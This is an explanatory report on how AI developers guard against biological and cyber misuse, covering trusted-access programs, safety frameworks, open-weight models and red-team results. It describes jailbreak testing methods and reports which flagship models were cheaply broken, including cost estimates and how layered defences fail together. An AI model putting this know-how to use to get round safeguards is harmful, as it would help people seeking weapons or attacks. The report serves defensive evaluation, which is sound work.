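OpenAI launched its biodefense program on May 29, 2026, to give people preparing for epidemics a head start. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes two parts of the program. In one, OpenAI pays for outside developers to use GPT-Rosalind to build tools for tasks like detecting outbreaks early or modeling how a disease spreads. In the other, it gives the model to selected agencies of the US government and its allies.

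The first partners included Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on treatments for emerging biological threats, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory planned to use the model to screen altered enzymes for treatments and to study new threats.

OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* asks developers to explain the problem, why AI would help, how they will work responsibly and how they will share the results. It gives priority to projects with a clear plan for sharing. This makes sense for a tool that forecasts hospital admissions, but sharing a tool that predicts which mutations make a virus more dangerous needs more care. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, an action plan from June 2026, excludes planning, carrying out or troubleshooting dangerous gain-of-function research,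 as defined by the US government, from approved uses. Such research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily.

The government has left most of the other conditions to OpenAI. Buntz noted that the program began about a week after President Trump postponed an order that would have set up a government review of the most powerful models before release. OpenAI was therefore deciding which public-health agencies would get early access, and on what terms.

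### Anthropic's promised program

Anthropic needs a similar program because Fable 5 still blocks some professional biology work. In August the company promised trusted access for vetted researchers. The Next Web's article on the promise included no start date or entry conditions, so biologists could not tell from it whether a university laboratory would qualify.

Anthropic already exempts some users from its classifiers, but its program for security professionals does not help biologists. A hospital could qualify to use Mythos to investigate a network breach and still have its virologists' questions blocked.

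### Vetting scientists instead of judging designs

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that filters are a poor fit for biology and that developers should pay more attention to who is using a model. They write mainly about biological design tools, specialized models that predict or design proteins and genomes. Google DeepMind runs one such tool, AlphaFold Server, which scientists use to predict the shapes of proteins.

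They argue that a filter can't reliably block dangerous proteins because current science can't reliably predict what a protein will do. Software can compare a new design with known pathogens and toxins, but a new kind of threat may not resemble any of them. Databases that describe what proteins do are incomplete, and filters that look for suspicious words are easy to get around. A developer that relies on these methods must either block much legitimate research or let dangerous designs through.

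Feldman and colleagues suggest a three-tier system for biology, modeled on the rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering. A bank can't tell from one transfer whether the money came from crime, so it verifies its customers' identities and watches for unusual patterns.

In the first tier, scientists apply through their university, hospital or company. The institution confirms who they are and what they want to do, and accepts responsibility for vetting them. The developer decides which institutions to trust, sets stricter conditions for riskier models, and rejects any person or organization on a government sanctions list. Independent researchers need an institution to sponsor them.

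The second tier screens the model's designs and sends any match to a human reviewer instead of blocking it automatically. Suppose a design resembles part of an influenza virus. If the scientist said they are working on a flu vaccine, the reviewer can let them continue. If they said they are studying mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, the reviewer has good reason to ask questions.

The third tier looks for behavior over weeks or months that doesn't fit the stated purpose. Feldman and colleagues want a person to make any decision to suspend a user, and they want developers to share lists of users and institutions they have banned. Shared lists would address a problem Anthropic ran into when the platform behind the chikungunya work sent sensitive questions to other companies' models after the bans.

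The United States already uses a similar system for dangerous microbes. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, the government decides which microbes and toxins to regulate and checks the people who want to work with them. The laboratories register, appoint a responsible official and control day-to-day access. GPT-Rosalind's rules are similar, since OpenAI approves the organization, which must then manage its own users.

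Feldman and colleagues accept that a good institution can still employ a dishonest scientist. A government running a weapons program can also set up an institution that looks respectable. The military research institute in the chikungunya case could presumably have vouched for the researchers.

Experience with DNA orders also suggests that judging people is hard. Edward You, who worked on biosecurity at the FBI, recalls in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that the officials and scientists who wrote the 2010 guidance for companies that make DNA had to consider both what customers were ordering and why. They made more progress on the first question because they had more expertise in biology than in human behavior. Feldman and colleagues propose relying more on the second question.

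On the comparison with banks, Feldman and colleagues point out that payment systems handle huge volumes despite identity checks. This is good evidence that the checks are practical, but it doesn't show how much crime they prevent. A scientist without a willing sponsor would lose access altogether, and Feldman and colleagues leave the design of an appeals process to each developer.

### Why general chatbots still need filters

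None of this means a company like OpenAI should remove the filters from ChatGPT. More than 900 million people use it each week, and no institution could vouch for most of them. Feldman and colleagues make a similar distinction, saying that popular chatbots have legitimate uses for much of the population, whereas few people outside research institutions need a tool that could design a pandemic virus.

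Dangerous requests are also easier to filter when their text reveals the danger. Someone with no training who wants to make a known pathogen has to ask for explanations, and a classifier can often recognize the person's aim from the question and the answer, without predicting how a new protein will behave. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the best systems refused more than 90% of high-risk biology requests. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66%, though it answered nearly all the safe ones. These results are far from perfect, but they show that filters can separate many dangerous requests from harmless ones.

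The distinction between chatbots and design tools is becoming less useful, though, because general models like Claude and GPT-6 now design proteins too. Their filters then have the problem that Feldman and colleagues describe, which may be why Anthropic diverts molecular design as a whole. A classifier can recognize a request to design a molecule even if nobody can predict whether the molecule would be dangerous. But a block that broad also stops people who are designing medicines, and a more accurate filter won't help them much until scientists get better at predicting what a molecule does. Until then, the developer can give them access only by finding out who they are.

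### Managed access to models and data

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, calls its approach "managed access". It is broader than AI companies' trusted-access programs because NTI also wants to control who can get the biological data that developers use to train models. Otherwise, someone without access to a powerful biological model might use the same data to build one.

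Jaime Yassif, writing for NTI, wants controls on the very large datasets that scientists will produce over the next few years, which make up most of the data future biological models will need. The riskiest data would have the strictest controls, other data would have lighter ones, and some would have none. She doesn't propose removing information about infectious diseases from the internet. She thinks that would probably fail, because the data are already public, and would harm research and public health systems that depend on them.

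NTI recommends similar tiers for the models themselves, and wants to make their security features hard to remove. This is particularly important for open-weight models, because the developer can't control their users.

RAND's August report also recommends protecting some biological data and tools. The report's nine measures include this, making weapons materials harder to get, and detecting misuse early. Guerra told Owens she was more concerned about openly available data and tools than about those that drug companies already keep private. She favors producing much more data to help cure diseases while limiting the most dangerous datasets to legitimate scientists.

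It is hard to decide which datasets to control. Yassif says it is still unclear whether controls on data about human pathogens would be enough, or whether they would have to cover other kinds of biology. Narrow controls might miss data that a capable model could use to design something dangerous, but broad ones would require many biologists who don't work with dangerous pathogens to apply for the kind of data they can now download.

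## How alike are the safeguards of different developers?

Restricting one company's models or data does little good if people can get the same help from another company. The public's protection therefore depends on how closely developers follow the shared design. Developers are much more alike in what they promise and which safeguards they use than in how well those safeguards work. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found that the cost of breaking through safeguards varied more than a hundredfold among leading models.

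### What the companies promise

Developers make most of their promises in the frameworks that set their capability thresholds. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

That same month, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. METR counted twelve published frameworks in 2025, so at least eight of the twenty companies had yet to publish one. The twelve included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceXAI, which was then called xAI. Bengio and colleagues note that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, so most of the frameworks were recent.

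The frameworks have a similar outline and cover similar dangers. METR describes them as plans for testing models for severe risks and reducing those risks through information security, safeguards on the released model, and accountability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, sees a consensus that the frameworks should include cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) covers both, along with the danger of models acting on their own.

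Developers differ more in the details. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, lists safeguards that correspond to all four parts of the shared design: safety training, monitoring, account moderation and user verification. It also lists detecting and patching jailbreaks, and paying bounties to people who find flaws. But it says only that Google's safeguards "may include" these measures, so Google could omit any of them without breaking a promise.

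Google does commit to a procedure. When a model reaches a threshold for misuse, Google develops and tests safeguards, and releases the model only after an internal body has judged the remaining risk acceptable. At the higher thresholds, it must also write a safety case, which is an argument showing how the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Outsiders could in principle check this argument.

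The thresholds are also hard to compare. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes figures for deaths and economic damage, while Google gives none. In April 2026, Google added a lower threshold for weapons that could cause "significant but not severe" harm. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research group GovAI welcomed the lower threshold but complained that Google doesn't explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins.

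The companies also have different attackers in mind. OpenAI's High level in biology concerns help for novices, whereas Google's thresholds concern people or groups with low to medium resources. A model that helps a small, trained team but not a beginner might therefore cross only Google's threshold.

Developers also differ on whether safeguards must cover their own employees. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards even inside the company once a model reaches the Critical level. Google requires its misuse safeguards only when it releases a model to outsiders, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to prevent misuse by its own staff. Google may also skip its full assessment before giving a model to a few trusted testers, if an internal body accepts the risk.

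### Measuring safeguards against a rival's

Google's framework lets the company consider its rivals' safeguards when deciding whether its own are good enough, but does not commit it to matching prevailing industry safeguards. One factor in that decision is "what capabilities and mitigations are available on other publicly available models". Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if a similar model with few safeguards is already public.

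A standard based on added risk is sensible up to a point, since refusing an answer that a free model would give achieves little. But such a standard can let the total risk grow.

Suppose 100 people want help with a weapon and each tries every available model once. Whether one model helps a person doesn't depend on whether another did. The first company's model helps 50 of the 100. A second company releases a model that helps one in five of those who ask, including 10 of the 50 people whom the first model refused. A third company's model, which also helps one in five, adds 8 more people, and a fourth adds about 6. The total rises from 50 to about 74, but each release adds less than the one before, even though the safeguards haven't improved.

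Real failures are not independent, because a disguise that works on one model may also work on another. When it does, later releases add even less risk than in the example. Either way, the first company's weak safeguards make every other company's release look safer. If several companies judge their releases this way, none has a strong reason to be the first to tighten its safeguards.

Google acknowledges in the framework that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant organizations provide similar protection. This is a good argument for a common rule, but it leaves open what Google should do while a rival falls short. The comparison is also only one of several factors, along with how effective the safeguards are, how widely Google plans to release the model, and the record of past misuse.

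The absolute part of Google's test has become stricter. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, gave the example of tests showing that safeguards had made a model substantially less risky than it would be without them. The 2026 version gives the example of tests suggesting that attackers are unlikely to get around the safeguards. A weak filter could pass the earlier test by stopping most casual attempts, but it would be less likely to pass the later one. Both versions include a comparison with other companies' models.

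Comparison with rivals can also raise standards. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which METR (2025) interprets as a duty to meet and exceed best practice. Under that duty, a company has to do more when its rivals improve, whereas Google's rule can reduce Google's obligations after a rival's weak release.

### Which safeguards the companies use

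Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models and use nearly the same safeguards. Each company was using the safeguard by the date given below and may have started earlier.

| Safeguard | Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Biology | Deployed by May 2025 | Deployed by July 2025 | Deployed by October 2026 |
| Refusal training | Cybersecurity | Deployed by September 2025 | Deployed by February 2026 | Deployed by October 2026 |
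| Classifiers or similar real-time monitors | Biology | Deployed by May 2025 | Deployed by April 2025 | Deployed by November 2025 |
| Classifiers or similar real-time monitors | Cybersecurity | Deployed by June 2026 | Deployed by May 2026 | Deployed by October 2026 |
| Account-level monitoring | Biology | Deployed by May 2026 | Deployed by July 2025 | Deployed by October 2026 |
| Account-level monitoring | Cybersecurity | Deployed by March 2025 | Deployed by February 2024 | Deployed by September 2026 |
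| Trusted access | Biology | Promised in August 2026 | Deployed by April 2026 | No program named in its October 2026 safety report |
| Trusted access | Cybersecurity | Deployed by April 2026 | Deployed by February 2026 | Deployed by July 2026 |

Most of Google's dates come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which describes the safeguards on its most powerful model at the time. Google was almost certainly training models to refuse harmful requests long before 2026, so the late dates don't mean it started late.

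The companies introduced their biology safeguards within months of one another. Anthropic published its classifier method first, but OpenAI was running a monitor on its public models a month before Anthropic put classifiers on Claude Opus 4. Google then reported its own real-time monitoring.

Trusted access for cybersecurity spread just as fast, with all three companies offering some version of it within six months. Google had announced an experimental cybersecurity model in April 2025 (Burzstein and Tishchenko, 2025, *Google announces Sec-Gemini v1, a new experimental cybersecurity model*). In July 2026 it went further and reserved a new model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, for governments and trusted partners, who would use it through CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and repairing software flaws.

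On September 2, Google started the Fairwind Program for selected cloud customers, government agencies and security partners (Google, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). Four weeks later, it extended the restrictions to its main line of models by withholding Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Argon went first to Fairwind members, according to Kovacs's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026).

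In late October, Google initially limited access to Gemini 4 Carbon to vetted defenders, much as Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview that April. Kovacs (2026) reported the restriction in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*, along with the model's score of 88.2% on a test of working with software vulnerabilities.

The programs' smaller rules are also similar. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* requires phishing-resistant login methods and forbids members to share or resell access, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Members may simulate attacks they have permission to carry out, reverse-engineer software, and analyze malware. Only their security, incident-response and penetration-testing teams may use the model, and members must keep track of who uses it.

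An independent researcher can apply to Anthropic's lowest tier or to OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, but Google doesn't describe a similar route into Fairwind for individuals. Fairwind applicants go through their Google Cloud account team, and Google describes background checks only for organizations.

The developers differ most clearly in biology. Only OpenAI has working programs for biologists who need fewer restrictions, though Anthropic has promised one. The only trusted-access program in Google's Argon report is Fairwind, which is for cybersecurity.

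The frameworks of SpaceXAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon aren't enough to add these companies to the table, because a framework doesn't show which safeguards a company is running. Microsoft and Amazon also complicate the comparison because they sell access to other developers' models. For example, a customer who uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock is subject to Anthropic's safeguards, regardless of what Amazon has promised for its own models.

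### What the companies disclose

The amount of public evidence varies widely between safeguards marked "Deployed" in the table. Anthropic has published how much computing power its classifiers use, how often they block ordinary traffic, and how many hours people spent attacking them. OpenAI publishes the share of jailbreaks that its models withstand with the classifiers switched off. Google's Argon report is more than 90 pages long and covers tests of its safeguards in both domains, including how well they resist jailbreaks.

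Even detailed reports are hard to compare, because companies use different criteria for what counts as a universal jailbreak and measure refusals on different kinds of requests.

The companies disclose less about how they make decisions. The GovAI reviewer noted that Google doesn't explain in version 3.1 who can stop a release or what happens when its teams disagree. Google promises to involve outside experts only "as needed". Anthropic has committed to seeking outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions, and the reviewer wanted Google to publish similar reports. Google's Argon report, published six months after version 3.1, describes independent outside testing of the model, which is different from outside review of the company's judgment about it.

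The reviewer preferred Google's approach on one point. Google appeared to have kept everything in one framework, which makes it easier to find what the company has promised, while Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate documents to meet their legal obligations under Californian law and the EU code.

Google has also been vaguer about who gets access. It published no selection criteria when it announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). For Fairwind, it says it checks an organization's security history and record of ethical conduct. A firm would learn much less about its chances from this than from Anthropic's detailed criteria.

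The gap is wider for some Chinese developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compared the safeguards of eight companies and gave the dates of frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but listed none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Outsiders therefore had no comparable public promise to hold those three companies to. The three may still have had safeguards, since a company can run filters without publishing a framework.

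### Models that anyone can download

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba also release model weights. Most of the shared safeguards do not work on downloaded copies of these models, which keep only the safeguards built in through training.

In the earlier example, refusal training and a classifier each missed one harmful request in 20, so an attacker needed about 400 attempts for a 63% chance of success. A downloaded copy of the model has no classifier, so 20 attempts give about the same chance, and nobody can ban the user.

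Even this is optimistic, because users can change the model itself. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that people can remove the safeguards from open-weight models within minutes. Closed models can have a related weakness if the developer lets customers fine-tune them, but the developer can still monitor the fine-tuned model and withdraw it.

People do misuse altered copies. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This shows that some criminals will take the trouble to use an altered model, but it doesn't show how many people would use a modified language model to attack a network or make a weapon.

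Chinese developers can still protect the services they host themselves. DeepSeek can filter requests and close accounts on its chat service, as OpenAI can on ChatGPT. The protection is weaker, though, because a blocked user can download the same DeepSeek model or use it through another host. A strict filter on the official service would mostly stop people who lack the skill or equipment to go elsewhere. That may still be worthwhile in biology, where developers worry about beginners.

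The limit applies to any company that publishes weights, wherever it is based. Google's framework allows it to accept a lower level of security for a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks, but it must still find the remaining risk of misuse acceptable.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Because filters and bans aren't part of a model's weights, developers of open models have more reason to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. They can remove it from the training data, or train the finished model to lose it, which is called unlearning. Bengio and colleagues find that a little further training easily reverses unlearning. Removing the material before training seems to last better, probably because the model has no hidden knowledge to recover, so a user would have to supply the missing material.

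Developers who filter training data can't be sure they have found every dangerous document, because the datasets are so large. Filtering also offers less protection against someone who already knows which scientific papers matter, because that person could give them to the model to read.

Filtering training data suits biology better than cybersecurity. A developer can leave out some specialized virology and still have a model that writes letters, software and legal summaries, but it can't separate hacking from ordinary programming as easily. OpenAI took a milder step with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which it gave no specific training in virology.

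### Restricting downloads or controlling chips

Governments could instead restrict the release of the weights of powerful models. Gomes argues that this may reduce safety unless people have a supervised alternative. Most countries lack the computers to train a leading model, so downloading one is among the few ways they can build their own AI services. If they lose that option, Gomes expects some users to turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools or foreign providers that nobody monitors.

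The evidence for this is indirect. Gomes cites a US case involving at least $160 million of smuggled Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The smuggling case shows that buyers evade hardware controls, and the survey shows that office workers ignore their employers' rules. Neither shows that restricting weights would increase the number of attacks. It is still reasonable to expect some of the lost demand to move somewhere less visible.

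Gomes proposes moving part of the control to the chips. Future chips could verify what software they are running, and data centers could limit large jobs that lack this verification. An international body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's would oversee the system. Laws making companies liable for harmful modified models would add another safeguard.

Unlike a classifier, a chip control could still work after the weights had left the developer. But replacing the chips already in use would take years, a difficulty Gomes acknowledges. Small models can also run on consumer hardware, so chip controls would be most effective for the largest models and would do little about a capable model that fits on a laptop.

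## How well do the safeguards hold up when tested?

The shared safeguards can all work together only when the developer hosts the model, so tests of hosted models are the fairest measure of the design. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, tried the same attacks on the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. It bypassed the safeguards on two of the models cheaply and found no reliable way to bypass them on the other two.

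### How FAR.AI compared the models

Timm and colleagues began their comparison with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half are technical and would be dangerous to answer no matter who asked. The other half are simpler but plainly malicious. The researchers tried to avoid dual-use questions, which a model may be right to answer, and two outside experts checked each technical request for dual use. The experts disagreed about some of the chemical and explosives requests, which overlap with ordinary industrial work, but the models refused almost all of those too when no jailbreak was used.

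The researchers collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from public sources, that they could combine in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random to represent an attacker with little skill. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, chose another 500 to represent an attacker who knows what tends to work.

Trying all 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 conversations per model, so Timm and colleagues tested the attacks in three rounds and dropped those that failed. In each domain, an attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests, and then on at least half of a new set of 24. Attacks that passed both rounds were tried on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them, or 54 requests, in at least one domain. Anthropic's standard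 for its 2026 classifiers was stricter in one way, since a universal jailbreak had to get answers to every target question, but there were only eight questions.

A language model graded the answers on how fully they complied, whether they addressed the request, and how much of the expected harmful content they contained. An answer had to pass all three checks to count as a success. To test the grader, FAR.AI's red-teamers judged 600 answers by hand. The grader's verdicts matched theirs on 89% of the answers. It passed only 2.3% of the answers they judged failures, but it failed 23.6% of those they judged successes.

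These misses can keep a successful attack below the 75% bar. If the grader missed successes evenly across attacks, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach it. In biology, where the grader missed a third of the real successes, an attack that worked every time would score only about 67% on average. The misses probably weren't spread evenly, since a clear, detailed answer is easier to recognize than a borderline one, and ten attacks did reach the bar in biology against an older Grok model. Still, the counts of universal jailbreaks are probably too low, and a count of zero in biology is weak evidence of safety.

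### Two models broke and two held

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference against the weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of those the red-teamer chose. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The red-teamer hadn't tailored the attacks to either model, so someone who did would probably have found more universal attacks.

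Safeguards in some domains cost even less to break than the overall figures in the table. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), put the cost for Grok 4.5 at $24 in cybersecurity alone. The overall figure is higher because it counts an attack only once, even if it works in several domains.

Both models ran at their highest reasoning settings, so low settings don't explain the results. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, because it has more chance to detect a suspicious request.

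The random and expert-chosen attacks exposed nearly the same weaknesses. Across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and five domains, random attacks almost always did best where the expert's attacks did best. Developers can therefore find many of their own weak points with cheap automated testing.

FAR.AI also tested the previous generation of models and found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either, so the results for Anthropic and OpenAI don't depend on a single release. SpaceXAI's results were mixed. In biology, expert-chosen attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

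### What the comparison leaves out

The most important limit is that FAR.AI tried only fixed attacks. The researchers wrote every message in advance, including the follow-ups, whereas real attackers can adjust an attack after seeing how the model responds. Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks for later because testing them on so many requests would have cost too much, but they acknowledge these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-protected models.

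The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore show that the models resist widely known attacks that take little effort. They are weak evidence of how the models would hold up against a skilled team with weeks to work. In Anthropic's red-teaming, outside experts eventually found a universal jailbreak for one version of its classifiers, and a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 was already in dispute in June.

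Even for random attacks, 1,000 failed tries don't rule out that some would work. If three in every 1,000 random attacks were universal, FAR.AI would still have had about a 5% chance of finding none. The table therefore gives only a lower limit on the cost for the two stronger models.

The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. A beginner would need to spend time or money building something similar, so $58 isn't what an ordinary criminal would pay. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the prices, and Timm and colleagues found that the ranking stayed the same when they estimated the cost in other ways.

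The researchers also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Earlier research found that jailbreaks could make a model's answers worse, which would give some accidental protection. Timm and colleagues cite newer work suggesting that the effect disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't rely on it.

All the tests took place in chat, without tools or agents. They measured only the models' answers, not whether the developer detected the attacker. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts in total. Even a small part of that traffic from one account would give a monitoring team plenty to investigate, and a ban could raise the attacker's costs well above the published figures.

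### The Minimal Standard

Alongside the results, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a short specification of what every leading model should withstand. Under the standard, a developer should have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that stop the listed types of jailbreak, and easy-to-find combinations of them, from reliably producing usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI chose types of attack that published methods can already block, and more than one developer uses those methods in its products.

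Timm and colleagues recommend filters and activation monitors like Anthropic's and OpenAI's, along with monitoring a model's written reasoning and training it to put the developer's rules above the user's instructions. Developers should also test combinations of attacks, because a model that resists two techniques separately may fail against both together.

A model that fails the standard has weaknesses that its developer could have fixed with known methods. The standard doesn't cover every kind of attack, so a model that passes may still be easy to break. FAR.AI plans to add harder attacks in later versions.

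FAR.AI's Minimal Standard uses a rival's strong safeguards to show what every other developer could be doing, whereas Google's framework can make Google's own release look safer because a rival's safeguards are weak. The weakness of FAR.AI's approach is that the bar depends on current practice, so if every developer neglected the same problem, FAR.AI would have no deployed defense to cite.

The standard also sets no limit on false positives, so a model that refused everything would pass. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the company's Safety Index, launched on December 1, which combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. The index covers mainly requests that almost everyone would condemn, so it is less useful for judging how models handle the dual-use questions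 that cause biologists and security staff the most trouble.

FAR.AI can't make anyone follow its standard. It suggests that governments require compliance when they buy AI services, use the standard to decide which models need closer testing, and refer to it in international talks. A purchasing rule would give developers a financial reason to comply without a new law, though it would have little effect on companies that don't sell to governments.

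### How much harder have models become to break?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023, longer than FAR.AI has. Its testers have tried adaptive attacks as well as fixed ones. By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it tested.

Some models have become much harder to jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed about 40 times as long to jailbreak the second. Davies gave the times as about ten minutes and seven hours in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work. An expert could still jailbreak the second model in about one working day, though few criminals have that expertise.

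The fortyfold increase comes from only two models and applies to biological misuse, where developers have concentrated their efforts. AISI reports that safeguards have become harder to break for certain models and kinds of request, so the figure doesn't mean AI models in general became 40 times harder to break.

Greater capability does not seem to explain much of the improvement. Davies found that a model's capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the UK's AISI concluded that the differences usually came from how much effort and money a company had put into its defenses. FAR.AI's results fit this explanation. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and repair since Anthropic and OpenAI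 introduced their layered defenses in mid-2025.

If effort is the main cause, SpaceXAI and Google could probably close much of the gap without a scientific advance. A company's more capable models also wouldn't necessarily be harder to misuse.

In February 2026, AISI reported that an automated attack had got past both Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, though it triggered many flags, which developers can act on through account-level monitoring.

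Meanwhile, safeguard failures have become more serious because the models can do more. AISI found that people without scientific training who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that someone with such a plan is still far from producing a virus.

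### Tests of newer models

FAR.AI's July results don't cover GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a company that specializes in attacking AI models, includes versions of both. Gray Swan estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will succeed:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
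| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

An attacker can try again, so even these low rates can leave a good chance of eventual success. If each attempt had an independent 2.9% chance, someone attacking GPT-6.2 Astra would be more likely than not to succeed within 24 attempts. For Gemini 4 Neon, at 6.2%, it would take 11 attempts. In practice attempts aren't independent, because a model that detects one version of an attack will often detect the next.

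A single success is also much less than a universal jailbreak, so Gray Swan's numbers can't show whether Google has closed the gap that FAR.AI found. On this measure, though, OpenAI's newest models and Google's were within a factor of about four of each other.

Results vary more across the industry. In a public contest in the second half of November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages trying to break a group of models. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, failing in 0.3% of attempts, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, failing in 11.4%.

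Test results can go out of date even without a new model release, because developers adjust safeguards on models already in use. SecureBio repeats its BioTIER test, a set of 542 biology requests, on a range of models. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), most scores stayed flat between early October and early November, but the share of harmless requests that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. That change helped honest biologists, but a safeguard could also weaken in the same way. A system card wouldn't record either change, because it usually describes a model at launch.

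### When layers fail together

How much protection several layers provide depends on whether they fail on the same requests. Take three safeguards that each miss 10% of harmful requests: refusal training, a check on the request and a check on the answer. If they fail independently, the share that gets through is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If all three layers have the same weakness, whatever gets past the first also gets past the others, and up to 10% gets through. The second and third layers then add cost and false positives but no protection.

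Real systems probably fall somewhere in between. Let s be the share of harmful requests that beat all three layers because of a common weakness. If the layers fail independently on everything else, and each still misses 10% overall, the total share that gets through is:

s + (0.1 − s)³ / (1 − s)²

Even if s is only 1%, the total is about 1.1%, which is 11 times what it would be if the layers were fully independent. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would lower the total only from about 1.07% to 1.01%. The developer would then do better to look for the shared weakness than to add another filter.

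These averages also combine well-disguised requests with badly disguised ones. A skilled attacker who finds the common weakness, or in the extreme case a universal jailbreak, will use it every time, so the average is a poor guide to that person's chances.

Some combinations of safeguards are less likely to fail together. The same disguised request may get past both a model and a classifier trained on similar examples. Account monitoring and identity checks use other evidence, such as how often someone tries and who they are, so clever wording is less effective against them.

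Layers can also hide one another's failures. In SecureBio's test without classifiers, the early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused every one. Testing only the finished product would have missed this change.

SecureBio's finding matters most for trusted access. When a developer removes the classifiers for an approved user, the model's own refusals may be the only safeguard left that can stop a dangerous answer. If those refusals have disappeared without the developer noticing, it is giving that user much more access than it intended.

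### How one weak developer undoes the others' work

An attacker who fails with one model can try another. Suppose three of four equally capable models each let 1% of attackers through, and the fourth lets through half. If the results are independent, someone who tries all four has about a 51% chance of success. Cutting the failure rate of the first three models tenfold, to 0.1%, lowers that chance only to about 50%. Cutting the fourth model's rate from 50% to 10% instead lowers it to about 13%.

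Once a few companies have good safeguards, the public gains most from improvements at the company with the weakest ones. Careful developers bear the burden of their safeguards, including complaints from blocked customers, but a careless rival can cancel most of the benefit and may even win some of those customers.

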